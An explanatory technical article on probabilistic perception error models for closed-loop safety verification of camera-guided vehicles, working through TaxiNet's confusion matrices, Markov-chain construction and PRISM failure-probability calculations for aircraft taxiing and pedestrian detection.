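# Probabilistic models of neural perception error in closed-loop safety verification

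## Why the camera and network are replaced by an error model

Closed-loop safety verification uses mathematical analysis to predict how a controlled vehicle will behave as its sensing, decisions and motion affect one another. For a vehicle that steers by camera, the obstacle is the camera and the neural network that interprets its images, because nobody has an exact model of the two that a computer can analyze. An approach that emerged in the early 2020s replaces both with a *perception error model*, often called a probabilistic abstraction of perception, which gives a probability distribution over the network's outputs for each true state of the vehicle. Engineers estimate these distributions from labelled images, combine them with a model of the controller and the vehicle, and compute the probability that the whole loop fails.

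### One pass around the loop

The usual example is an aircraft taxiing at an airport. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft's true state $s$ consists of its cross-track error (its distance from the centre line) and its heading error (its angle to that line). A camera on the aircraft takes an image, and a perception network named TaxiNet turns the image into an estimate $\hat s$ of the state. The controller $\pi$ then picks a steering action $u = \pi(\hat s)$, and the aircraft's dynamics $f$ determine the new state $s' = f(s, u)$. The camera takes its next image from the new position. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

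The controller acts on the estimate and has no access to the true state. A misreading on the centre line may cause only a small unnecessary turn, after which the next image is taken from a slightly different position, where the network may be more or less reliable. The same misreading near the edge of the taxiway can end the run. The network's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway, which also depends on where the errors occur and how the controller responds to them.

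### What blocks an exact analysis

Engineers have long-standing methods for the controller and the dynamics. Perception is harder, most obviously because the network is so large. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. Existing tools can prove properties of neural networks by bounding their outputs over a given region of inputs, but Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that these tools scale only to networks of modest size. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an emergency-braking problem with images of only 32 by 32 pixels and split the possible starting states into small cells. In about ten GPU-hours, they verified 55 cells when the network that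 estimates distance had 112,000 parameters, but only 10 with a network of the same kind that had 1.73 million.

Even with faster tools, someone would still have to specify which images to check. One true state corresponds to a great many images, because the light, the weather, the skid marks on the tarmac and the visible stretch of painted line all vary while the aircraft's distance and angle stay the same. The camera therefore maps a state to a distribution over images, and no formula describes that distribution. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) write in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, for the taxiing problem, one would have to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, likewise find no established method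 for modelling the range of real-world images a system might encounter.

Exact camera models work in very simple worlds. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), describes one analysis that represents a synthetic scene as a collection of triangles and computes what a pinhole camera would record from each position. The analysis took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges and were far simpler than a real taxiway in the rain.

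### Learning a substitute for the camera

Katz and colleagues had earlier tried to get around the problem by training a second network to produce the images. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, covering one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, a type of model that learns to produce images resembling its training set. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers meant to account for the differences between images taken from the same state. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for existing verification tools.

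They then divided the state space into 16,384 cells, computed the smallest and largest steering command possible in each, and traced which cells the aircraft could reach. The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position within its limits, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. It also shows that the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward.

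The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and nothing in it connects those images to the ones a real camera would take. Katz and colleagues checked the generator by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could make. This is useful for comparing generators, but it uses the same simulated images that trained them. They also narrowed the range of the latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the extremes gave images with odd artefacts. The change was reasonable, but it shows how much the set of "possible images" in such a proof can depend on the designer's judgement.

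Later work has improved the generator and the verifier but has not closed this gap. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that a substitute camera lead the controller to the same actions as the real one, even if the pixels differ. Akinwande and colleagues tie the latent numbers to physical quantities such as lighting, so that a guarantee covers a recognisable range of conditions. They also completed the analysis of an older grey-scale braking benchmark, which took 1,043 GPU-hours. The generator in that benchmark scored 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out camera frames, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the proof applies to a rather poor approximation of the camera. Their own grey-scale model scores 0.713, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates it to the real camera.

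Another limit of these methods is that they only sort starting states into safe, unsafe and undecided, so a failure that needs a one-in-a-million image counts the same as one that happens on every other run. Because the network is expected to make occasional mistakes, it is more useful to know how often those mistakes add up to an accident.

### Removing the images from the analysis

The error model gets rid of images altogether. Write $c(s)$ for the distribution of images that the camera produces in state $s$, and $p$ for the perception network. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the two together with a single map

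$$\alpha(s, \hat s) = \Pr_{\text{img} \sim c(s)}\,[\,p(\text{img}) = \hat s\,],$$

the probability that the network reports $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. Once the engineer has divided positions and headings into a finite number of classes, $\alpha$ is just a table with a row for each true state and a column for each possible report. The number of classes fixes its size. A network with a billion parameters gets the same table as a network with a thousand, and the builder needs no access to the inside of either, only a set of images with known true states on which to count the errors (a confusion matrix, which the next section takes up).

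A drawback of the table is that it records only how errors depend on the true state. If the same patch of glare causes two errors in a row, the model treats them as independent draws from the same row.

With $\alpha$ in place the loop becomes a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state comes from a distribution that depends only on the current state. Watson and colleagues build its transition probabilities by adding up the reports that lead to the same place:

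$$P(s, s') = \sum_{\hat s} \alpha(s, \hat s)\,[\,f(s, \pi(\hat s)) = s'\,],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

A three-state chain with invented numbers is enough to show how this works. The aircraft is near the *centre* of the taxiway, near the *edge*, or *off* it, and it cannot return once it is off. The network can report "centre" or "edge". The controller steers straight if the report is "centre" and makes a correcting turn if it is "edge".

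| True state | Network's report | Probability | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 0.9 | Straight | Centre |
| Centre | Edge | 0.1 | Correct | Edge |
| Edge | Edge | 0.8 | Correct | Centre |
| Edge | Centre | 0.2 | Straight | Off |

The probabilities in the table are the error model. The last two columns show the controller and the dynamics, which are deterministic.

### Asking for a failure probability

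Engineers query such a model in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a formal language for properties of Markov models. In the query `P=? [F off]`, `P=?` means "what is the probability" and `F` means "at some point in the future", so the result is the probability that the system eventually reaches the state *off*. Păsăreanu and colleagues use two queries of this form, one for leaving the taxiway and one for turning too far.

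"Eventually" needs care. In the three-state chain the answer is 1, since there is always some chance of drifting off and never any chance of coming back. The useful version sets a time limit, as in `P=? [F<=10 off]`. Let $x_n$ and $y_n$ be the probabilities of going off within $n$ steps from the centre and from the edge, with $x_0 = y_0 = 0$. Then

$$x_n = 0.9\,x_{n-1} + 0.1\,y_{n-1}, \qquad y_n = 0.2 + 0.8\,x_{n-1}.$$

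An aircraft that starts at the centre goes off within two steps with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Within ten steps the probability is 0.156.

PRISM and Storm are programs that do this for models far too large to calculate by hand. The user specifies the variables, the transition rules and the query, and the program builds the set of reachable states and solves the resulting equations numerically. Unlike running many simulations, this method, called *probabilistic model checking*, accounts for every path through the model, including the rare ones. For the taxiing system, PRISM answered a query over 30 steps in under a tenth of a second on a laptop, and TaxiNet's 24 layers did not affect the time.

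Some outcomes in a model have no sensible probability. For example, the label "edge" might cover a strip several metres wide. Whether one correcting turn brings the aircraft back to the centre depends on where in the strip it is, which the model does not record. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) can include both outcomes without assigning them probabilities. It is a Markov chain with added choices, and a rule called a scheduler makes each choice as the system runs. The model checker searches over all schedulers and returns the highest and lowest probabilities they can produce.

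Suppose a correcting turn at the edge may either return the aircraft to the centre or leave it at the edge. The ten-step failure probability then lies between 0.156, if every correction succeeds, and 0.410, if none does. A safety analysis uses 0.410 because it is an upper bound whatever pattern the corrections follow. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, since few aircraft will have every correction fail. Interval MDPs extend the same worst-case treatment to error rates that can be estimated from the data only to within a range.

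### Three different claims about the answer

Papers in this field attach the word "guarantee" to results of quite different strength, and the three-state chain can keep them apart.

Apart from numerical rounding, 0.156 is the exact ten-step failure probability of the chain in the table, but it may be wrong for the aircraft. If the real network misreads the edge as the centre 25% of the time, instead of the 20% in the table, the real failure probability is 0.192, so 0.156 is too low.

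*The model is conservative for the system.* This means that the failure probability computed from the model is never below the real one. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, state it in terms of safety: for a safety property $\psi$,

$$P^{\min}_{\text{model}}(\psi) \le P_{\text{system}}(\psi),$$

where the minimum runs over all schedulers. A chain with a misreading rate of 0.3 at the edge gives 0.227, which is above 0.192, so that chain is conservative for this aircraft. Conservative does not mean accurate. A model in which the network misreads every image would pass the test too, and would be no use to anybody. The practical trouble is that whoever builds the model does not know the 25%. Cleaveland and colleagues object to earlier work on this ground: a model fitted to observed error frequencies may not be conservative,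 and the checker could then approve an unsafe system.

*The model is conservative with a stated statistical confidence.* Suppose the engineers have 100 independent images taken at the edge, and the network misreads 20 of them. A standard binomial calculation puts the true misreading rate below 0.3 with better than 95% confidence. If the other numbers in the table are right, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the ten-step failure probability is at most 0.227. Here 0.227 is a bound on how often runs of the aircraft fail within ten steps, and 95% describes how reliably the method produces a valid bound. If many teams each gathered their own 100 images and applied the same method, at most one team in twenty would get a bound below the true value.

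Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, turn the last two claims into definitions. A model is *sound* if the real system's distribution over discretised trajectories is among the distributions that the model allows. It is *statistically sound* if this inclusion holds with at least a chosen probability over the random draw of the training data. This requirement is stricter than the inequality above because it applies to the system's whole behaviour, and so covers every property that an engineer might check on those trajectories.

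The 95% confidence level accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that their test images are independent samples from it. If engineers photographed the taxiway at noon and the aircraft taxis at dusk, the confidence level no longer applies, no matter how many images they collected.

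## Estimating the error model from labelled images

Engineers start building an error model by running the perception network on images whose true states they know and counting how often it outputs each class for each true class. The resulting table is called a *confusion matrix*. Machine-learning developers routinely make such tables to see where a classifier goes wrong, so one often exists before anyone considers verification.

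Let $C[s, y]$ be the number of test images with true state $s$ for which the network reported $y$. The estimate of the error model's entry $\alpha(s, y)$ is that count divided by the total of its row:

$$\hat\alpha(s, y) = \frac{C[s, y]}{\sum_{y'} C[s, y']}.$$

If the test set has $N_s$ independent images from state $s$, report $y$ is expected to appear $N_s\,\alpha(s, y)$ times, so dividing the count $C[s,y]$ by $N_s$ gives an estimate of $\alpha(s,y)$ that is correct on average. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed counts most probable. The log-likelihood of a row is $\sum_y C[s,y] \log \alpha(s,y)$. When this is maximised with the row summing to 1, $C[s,y]/\alpha(s,y)$ is the same for every $y$ that occurred, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts.

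### TaxiNet's outputs and classes

TaxiNet is a regression network that estimates position in metres and heading in degrees. Its layers include five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons, which combine them. Boeing gave Păsăreanu and colleagues 11,108 labelled test images, but not the training images. On the test images, TaxiNet's estimates are off by an average of 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading.

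The controller in the study works with classes, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the position range into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading range into three sectors of about 23 degrees each.

| Quantity | Class | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 (far left) | −8.0 m to −4.8 m |
| Position | 1 (left) | −4.8 m to −1.6 m |
| Position | 0 (centre) | −1.6 m to 1.6 m |
| Position | 2 (right) | 1.6 m to 4.8 m |
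| Position | 4 (far right) | 4.8 m to 8.0 m |
| Heading | 1 (left) | −35° to −11.67° |
| Heading | 0 (straight) | −11.67° to 11.66° |
| Heading | 2 (right) | 11.66° to 35° |

The table counts an error only when the true position and TaxiNet's estimate fall in different classes. If the aircraft is 1.7 metres right of the line and TaxiNet puts it at 1.5 metres, this counts as an error because a class boundary lies between the two values. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres to the right and TaxiNet puts it 1.5 metres to the left, the estimate counts as correct because both positions are in the same class. This is the right way to count for a controller that sees only the class, but the error rates apply only to these boundaries, and anyone who moves them has to count again.

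TaxiNet's outputs always lie within the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, so they can never indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway, even when it has.

### Working through the heading matrix

Of the 7,035 images in the "straight" class, TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing by 7,035 gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. The other rows are calculated the same way.

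| True heading | Reported straight (0) | Reported left (1) | Reported right (2) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (0) | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left (1) | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right (2) | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The numbers in brackets are the error model for heading. The zero in the second row means that the error did not occur in 2,101 images, but it may still be possible.

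TaxiNet's overall accuracy for heading is 69.99%, but its error rate varies widely between headings. Applying the overall error rate of 30% to every heading would be seven times too high for an aircraft pointing left and far too low for one pointing right, which TaxiNet misreads 48% of the time. The overall figure also depends on how Boeing put the dataset together, because it weights each heading by its number of images. The same network would score 71.6% if tested on equal numbers of each heading.

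Accuracy also doesn't show which wrong output the network gave. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet outputs "left" fourteen times as often as "right". A network with those two counts swapped would have the same accuracy, but its errors would make the controller turn the aircraft the other way.

Dividing by row totals removes the effect of the dataset's mix of headings, so engineers can include extra images of rare and dangerous states without distorting the estimates. Percentages calculated from column totals would still depend on that mix. For example, only 2,010 of TaxiNet's 4,360 reports of "left" (46%) were correct, and that percentage would change if the test set contained more straight images. The closed-loop model also uses the row probabilities because each step starts from a true state and samples a report.

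The position matrix has a more worrying pattern.

| True position | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 101 | 145 | 152 | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| Left | 11 | 992 | 1,686 | 4 | 0 | 2,693 |
| Centre | 0 | 40 | 3,440 | 604 | 0 | 4,084 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1,119 | 2,173 | 8 | 3,304 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 151 | 254 | 224 | 629 |

TaxiNet is correct 84% of the time at the centre and 25% of the time at the far left, where it most often classifies the aircraft as on the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good performance at the centre to training data in which the aircraft mostly followed the line. They also suggest that the camera's mounting may explain why TaxiNet does better when the aircraft heads left than when it heads right. Boeing began retraining the network because of these tables.

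They add that TaxiNet does not make "blatant" errors such as mistaking the left side of the line for the right. This is nearly true for position, with eight such errors in the whole table, but not for heading, where TaxiNet reported 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing images as left.

### One matrix for both quantities, or two

The aircraft's state is a pair, a position $c$ and a heading $h$, and TaxiNet reports a pair $(\hat c, \hat h)$. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate the two tables separately and multiply:

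$$\alpha\big((c,h),(\hat c,\hat h)\big) = \alpha_{\text{cte}}(c,\hat c)\;\alpha_{\text{he}}(h,\hat h).$$

The multiplication is valid only if the reported position does not depend on the aircraft's heading and the errors in the two reported numbers are independent for a given true state. Both conditions are doubtful because the two numbers come from the same image. An aircraft that points away from the painted line has less of it in view, which could affect the reported position, and a shadow across the line could easily cause errors in both numbers.

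If the row averages are the true error rates for an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight, its position report is wrong with probability 0.158 and its heading report with probability 0.325. Both reports are wrong in 5.1% of images if the errors are independent. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 0, if the errors never coincide, to 15.8%, if every position error comes with a heading error. Whether coinciding errors make the aircraft more or less safe depends on the controller, since two errors can cancel out.

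A joint table would remove the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more precise, but it would need more data. The two separate tables have 25 and 9 entries, while a joint table has 15 rows and 15 columns, or 225 entries. Some of its rows would have few images. If the 398 far-left images have the same mix of headings as the rest of the dataset, only about 71 of them point right, and the engineers would have to estimate 15 probabilities from those. The separate tables are a reasonable choice for 11,108 images because they give steadier estimates, but they rely on an untested assumption.

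### Reports that do not match the state

So far the network's report has had the same form as the state, which makes the table square. Watson and colleagues drop that requirement. In their version the state comes from a set $S$ and the report from a different set $Y$, so the table has a row for each member of $S$ and a column for each member of $Y$. The formula for the estimate stays the same. A table of this form is useful because many networks estimate only part of the state. For example, a network might estimate only position when the vehicle's motion also depends on heading. Heading then appears in the table's rows but not its columns.

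The columns can also be coarser than the rows. The taxiing controller steers the same way whether the report is "left" or "far left", so merging those two columns does not change the computed failure probability. In the far-left row, 246 of the 398 reports then fall under "left", and the share of useful reports rises from 25% to 62%. The remaining 152 reports, of "centre", are the errors that affect steering. All five rows must stay, because an aircraft at the far left is closer to the edge whatever the network reports.

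Watson and colleagues also estimate a separate table for each lighting condition, where a single table would average over all of them.

### Counting errors by their effect on the task

The idea of building a Markov chain from a confusion matrix predates the TaxiNet study. In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, Badithela explains that earlier robotics work had used Markov chains to analyze robots with faulty sensors, but had assumed that the error probabilities were already known. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, took the probabilities from a confusion matrix. (They put the true class in the columns, so their tables are the transpose of the ones above.)

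In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. It can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and at each step it acts on the network's latest output.

In one illustrative matrix, the network reports a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. Suppose the car starts at a speed of 10. It can stop in time only by slowing down at every one of the next ten steps. A report of "object" also makes the car slow down, so for the first nine steps that error does no harm. Only the last step, which takes the car from a speed of 1 to a standstill, needs the correct report. The probability of stopping is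 therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9} \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09,$$

which the paper misprints as 0.895. Requiring ten correct reports in a row would give 0.017, about a fifth of the right answer. The same confusion is harmless at one moment and decisive at another.

Badithela and colleagues use the example to question designers' tendency to favour recall over precision in safety-critical systems. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the network reports as pedestrians, and *precision* is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. In the example, a setting with higher recall and lower precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there. The specification forbids both failing to stop for a pedestrian and stopping when nobody is there, so maximising either measure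 does not satisfy it. How to trade them off depends on how bad each failure is, which the people who write the specification have to decide.

Two years later, the same team changed the confusion matrix in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023). They observe that an ordinary confusion matrix gives every object equal importance. This suits driving poorly in two ways.

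Distance is one factor that affects the error rate. A detector misses far more pedestrians at 90 metres than at 9, but a pooled table averages the miss rate over the whole approach. Badithela and colleagues instead make a separate table for each 10-metre band up to 100 metres, and the model uses the table for the distance at which the car makes its decision. In the notation above, this amounts to adding distance to the state $s$.

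A confusion matrix also depends on what it counts. Suppose five pedestrians are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds one. A matrix that counts objects records one success and four misses, even though the car has the information it needs to stop. The *proposition-labelled* confusion matrix therefore counts statements that the planner acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian" or "there is an obstacle". It counts each image once per distance band, under the set of statements that are true of the image, so the example above counts as one success.

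Both ideas were tested on YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a general photo collection, using 85 twenty-second scenes from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. When the results were counted by statements, it reported a pedestrian in 22 of the 81 cases with pedestrians but no obstacles, or 27%. It never reported both a pedestrian and an obstacle in the 20 cases where both were present.

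With these tables, the modelled car met its specification only about 20% of the time, even at a maximum speed of 1. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which used a single camera, had not been trained on nuScenes, and did not track detections from one frame to the next. Using distance bands roughly doubled the probability of success at low speeds, and counting by statements raised it further. Badithela and colleagues describe the higher figures as "less conservative", but they compared the models only with each other and not with a real car, so the results don't show which figures are more accurate. There is a good argument for the new tables, that they count the events the planner responds to, but it has not been tested by measurement.

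In the nuScenes tables, all 2,722 empty cases within 10 metres appear as correctly reported. This is because Badithela and colleagues discard any detection that has no matching label in the dataset, on the view that unlabelled objects are not relevant. The model therefore cannot represent a car that brakes for a pedestrian who does not exist, so readers should be cautious about the half of the specification that forbids stopping for nothing.

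Another way to give dangerous errors more weight is to build the weights into a score. *EPSM* (2025) does this for driving by combining a safety metric for lane detection with one for object detection that accounts for how severe an error's consequences would be. Such a score can help engineers choose between detectors, but it is computed offline and, according to the paper, cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. An error model does not require anyone to choose weights in advance, because the controller and the dynamics determine the effect of each error.

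### Continuous models for simulation

Dividing positions into classes discards the size of each error. A continuous model keeps it by treating the network's output as the true value plus a random error, $y = s + e$, where the distribution of $e$ may depend on $s$. For object detection, the model must also include the probability that the network misses the object.

Piazzoni and colleagues developed models of this kind, called perception error models (PEMs), to test self-driving software in simulation. The simulator provides the true position of every road user. The PEM shifts some of these positions, removes some objects, and passes the result to the driving software in place of the output of real sensors and networks. The simulator therefore doesn't need to generate realistic images, and the driving software can be as complex as that in a real car.

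Simulation, unlike model checking, only samples the possible runs. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, engineers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

Continuous models also depend on the assumed shape of the errors, and a convenient shape can fit badly. Suppose an engineer models TaxiNet's position errors with a bell curve centred on zero. To match the average absolute error of 1.185 metres, the curve needs a standard deviation of 1.49 metres. For images spread evenly over the "left" strip, this curve puts about 18% of the reports too close to the centre and another 18% too far out. The actual figures are 63% and 0.4%. The curve understates the dangerous mistake, reporting a position too close to the centre, by a factor of more than three because TaxiNet's errors lean towards the centre line. A curve whose mean shifts with the true position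 would fit better, but the engineer would need enough images at each position to estimate the shift.

### What each model needs from the data

| Error model | What the labels must include | What the engineer has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate position and heading tables | True position and heading class of each image | 34 probabilities for TaxiNet |
| Joint table | The same, with enough images of every combination | 225 probabilities |
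| Object classes by distance | Class and distance of every object | 90 probabilities for three classes and ten bands |
| Statements by distance | Every relevant object in each image, with its distance | 160 probabilities for two statements and ten bands |
| Continuous model | Exact true values, and missed objects for detection | The shape of the errors and how it changes with the state |

The statement-based table grows quickly because every combination of true statements needs its own row and column. Two statements give four combinations, but a planner that responded differently to ten kinds of object would need 1,024.

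The number of images can also overstate the amount of evidence. The estimate assumes that the images from a given state are independent draws, but nuScenes labels its scenes twice a second, so a pedestrian who waits at a crossing for ten seconds can appear in about twenty frames. If the detector misses that person in one frame because of a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next. The 152 pedestrians in the table are sightings of a smaller number of people, so the 20% detection rate is less certain than it would be with 152 independent draws.

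## Computing the failure probability of the closed loop: aircraft taxiing

An error model describes the perception error for a single camera image. To find the probability that an aircraft leaves the taxiway, engineers have to apply the model to a sequence of images, with a steering action and a movement after each one.

### From the error table to a transition table

The controller $\pi$ and the dynamics $f$ turn the error model into a table of transition probabilities. With $y$ for the network's report, the formula given earlier reads

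$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(s, y)\,[\,f(s, \pi(y)) = s'\,].$$

To fill in the row for state $s$, the engineer goes through the possible reports one at a time. For each report $y$ she looks up the action, works out where it takes the vehicle from $s$, and adds $\alpha(s, y)$ to the entry for that destination. (Watson and colleagues print the condition as $f(g(y)) = s'$, where $g$ is the controller. This leaves out the current state, although their definition of $f$ includes it.)

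Watson and colleagues make the error state *absorbing*, which means that a system that enters it never leaves. The probability of being in the error state after ten steps is then the probability of having failed at any point in those steps. If the error state were not absorbing, an aircraft that ran onto the grass at step three and rolled back at step five would count as safe at step ten.

### Working backwards from failure

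Let $V_k(s)$ be the probability that a vehicle in state $s$ fails within the next $k$ steps. It equals 1 in every error state, whatever $k$ is. In all other states $V_0(s) = 0$, because a vehicle with no steps left cannot fail. The remaining values follow from

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{y} \alpha(s, y)\, V_k\big(f(s, \pi(y))\big).$$

The vehicle's chance of failing within $k+1$ steps is its average chance of failing within $k$ steps from the state its next action leads to. The equations for $x_n$ and $y_n$ in the three-state example are this recursion written out explicitly. With 15 states, 15 possible reports and 29 steps, the computation takes only 6,525 multiplications.

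The recursion also gives the failure probability for every starting state at once, which helps when the vehicle's exact starting state is unknown. Watson and colleagues collect the values $V_H(s)$ for a run of $H$ steps into a vector $b$. If $x$ is the probability distribution over starting states, the failure probability is the product $x \cdot b$. If the failure probability must be at most $\epsilon$, the acceptable starting distributions are those that satisfy $x \cdot b \le \epsilon$. PRISM's own forward analysis, by comparison, begins from a single state or a finite set of states.

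### The controller and the motion of the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues published the PRISM code for their taxiing model, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The aircraft is in one of five strips with one of three headings, which gives 15 states besides the error states. The error model is the two TaxiNet tables worked out above, with each probability rounded to three decimals. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right, and it chooses as follows.

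| Reported position | Reported heading: straight | Reported heading: left | Reported heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Turn right | Turn left |
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Straight |
| Right or far right | Turn left | Straight | Turn left |

An aircraft that is left of the line and pointing right is already heading back toward it, so the controller lets it continue straight.

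The motion of the aircraft follows five rules.

| True heading | Action | New heading | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | Straight | Same strip |
| Straight | Turn | In the direction of the turn | One strip over, in the direction of the turn |
| Left or right | Straight | Unchanged | One strip over, in the direction of the heading |
| Left or right | Turn back | Straight | Same strip |
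| Left or right | Turn further the same way | Beyond 35 degrees | The run ends |

An aircraft that moves outwards from the far-left or far-right strip crosses the 8-metre limit, and this ends the run too.

These rules are deterministic, so each combination of state and action has exactly one outcome. Every failure in the model starts with a misreading by TaxiNet, because without mistakes an aircraft on the centre line would go straight indefinitely and an aircraft in any of the other 14 states would return to the line.

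### Two steps from the centre line

The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Each probability in the table below is the product of TaxiNet's position and heading probabilities for this state, because the model treats the two reports as independent.

| | Heading: straight (0.675) | Heading: left (0.304) | Heading: right (0.021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: centre (0.842) | 0.5684, straight | 0.2560, turn right | 0.0177, turn left |
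| Position: left (0.010) | 0.0068, turn right | 0.0030, turn right | 0.0002, straight |
| Position: right (0.148) | 0.0999, turn left | 0.0450, straight | 0.0031, turn left |

Adding the entries for each action gives probabilities of 0.614 for going straight, 0.121 for a left turn and 0.266 for a right turn. The aircraft takes the correct action, going straight, slightly more often than TaxiNet estimates both position and heading correctly (0.614 against 0.568). Almost all of the difference comes from images in which TaxiNet wrongly reports the position as right and the heading as left, because these two errors cancel out in the controller.

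After the first step the aircraft is in one of three states. If it went straight, it is still on the centre line and cannot break a limit on the next step. If it turned left, it is in the left strip and points left, and another left turn would take it past 35 degrees. TaxiNet reads left headings very well, and the chance of this is only 0.000043. If it turned right, it is in the right strip and points right, and the chance of a second right turn is 0.0368. The recursion combines the three:

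$$0.6136 \times 0 + 0.1207 \times 0.000043 + 0.2658 \times 0.0368 = 0.0098.$$

The aircraft therefore exceeds the heading limit within two steps in about 1% of runs, and in 99.9% of those failures it has turned right twice. It cannot leave the taxiway within two steps, because that would take three outward moves.

Right turns account for most of the failure probability for two reasons, both in the heading table. When TaxiNet misclassifies a straight heading, it usually outputs "left" and the controller turns right, so a first right turn is about twice as likely as a first left turn. The much larger effect comes at the second step. TaxiNet classifies 10.7% of images of a right-pointing aircraft as "left", and the controller then turns the aircraft further right. The table gives a rate of zero for the opposite mistake, but even if the true rate were one in a thousand, double left turns would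 add less than 0.0001 to the total.

Treating the two reports as independent matters far more. An aircraft in the right strip that points right will turn right again mainly when TaxiNet gets both quantities wrong in the same image, reporting the position as centre (0.339) and the heading as left (0.107). The model multiplies these probabilities and gets 0.036. If the heading error occurred only with the position error, the chance of a second right turn would be 0.108 and the two-step failure probability would be 0.029, three times the published model's figure. If the two errors never coincided, the failure probability could be practically zero. Both calculations leave the first step unchanged. The separate tables don't show how often the errors coincide, but this could be measured from the 11,108 images, because each has a label for both quantities.

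### Longer runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues give PRISM's results as graphs. The values below come from applying the recursion to the probabilities in their code. The code counts from 1 and stops when it reaches the constant $N$, so the aircraft takes $N - 1$ actions in each run.

| $N$ | Actions | Leaves the taxiway | Breaks the heading limit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
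| 4 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.330 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.213 | 0.255 | 0.467 |

PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for $N = 30$ on a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. This timing is for the model with a run-time guard, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report similar times for their other queries.

The failure probability keeps growing because the aircraft never reaches a state from which it is safe. After about ten steps, the surviving runs settle into a stable mix of states, and about 2.3% of them fail at each further step.

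The last column is the one to use for safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues query the two limits separately, but a run in their code stops as soon as the aircraft breaks either one. In the model, an aircraft that turns too far therefore cannot go on to leave the taxiway, although a real one might well do so. The 0.213 is the probability of leaving the taxiway without first turning too far, so it probably understates the total risk of leaving the taxiway. Because no run can end both ways, the two probabilities can be added to give the probability of breaking either limit.

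Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway and the system only steers the aircraft from one to the next. But the risk still accumulates over the legs of a trip. If a leg takes three actions and the aircraft begins every leg on the line and pointing straight, each leg fails with probability 0.026, and a trip of ten legs fails with probability 0.23.

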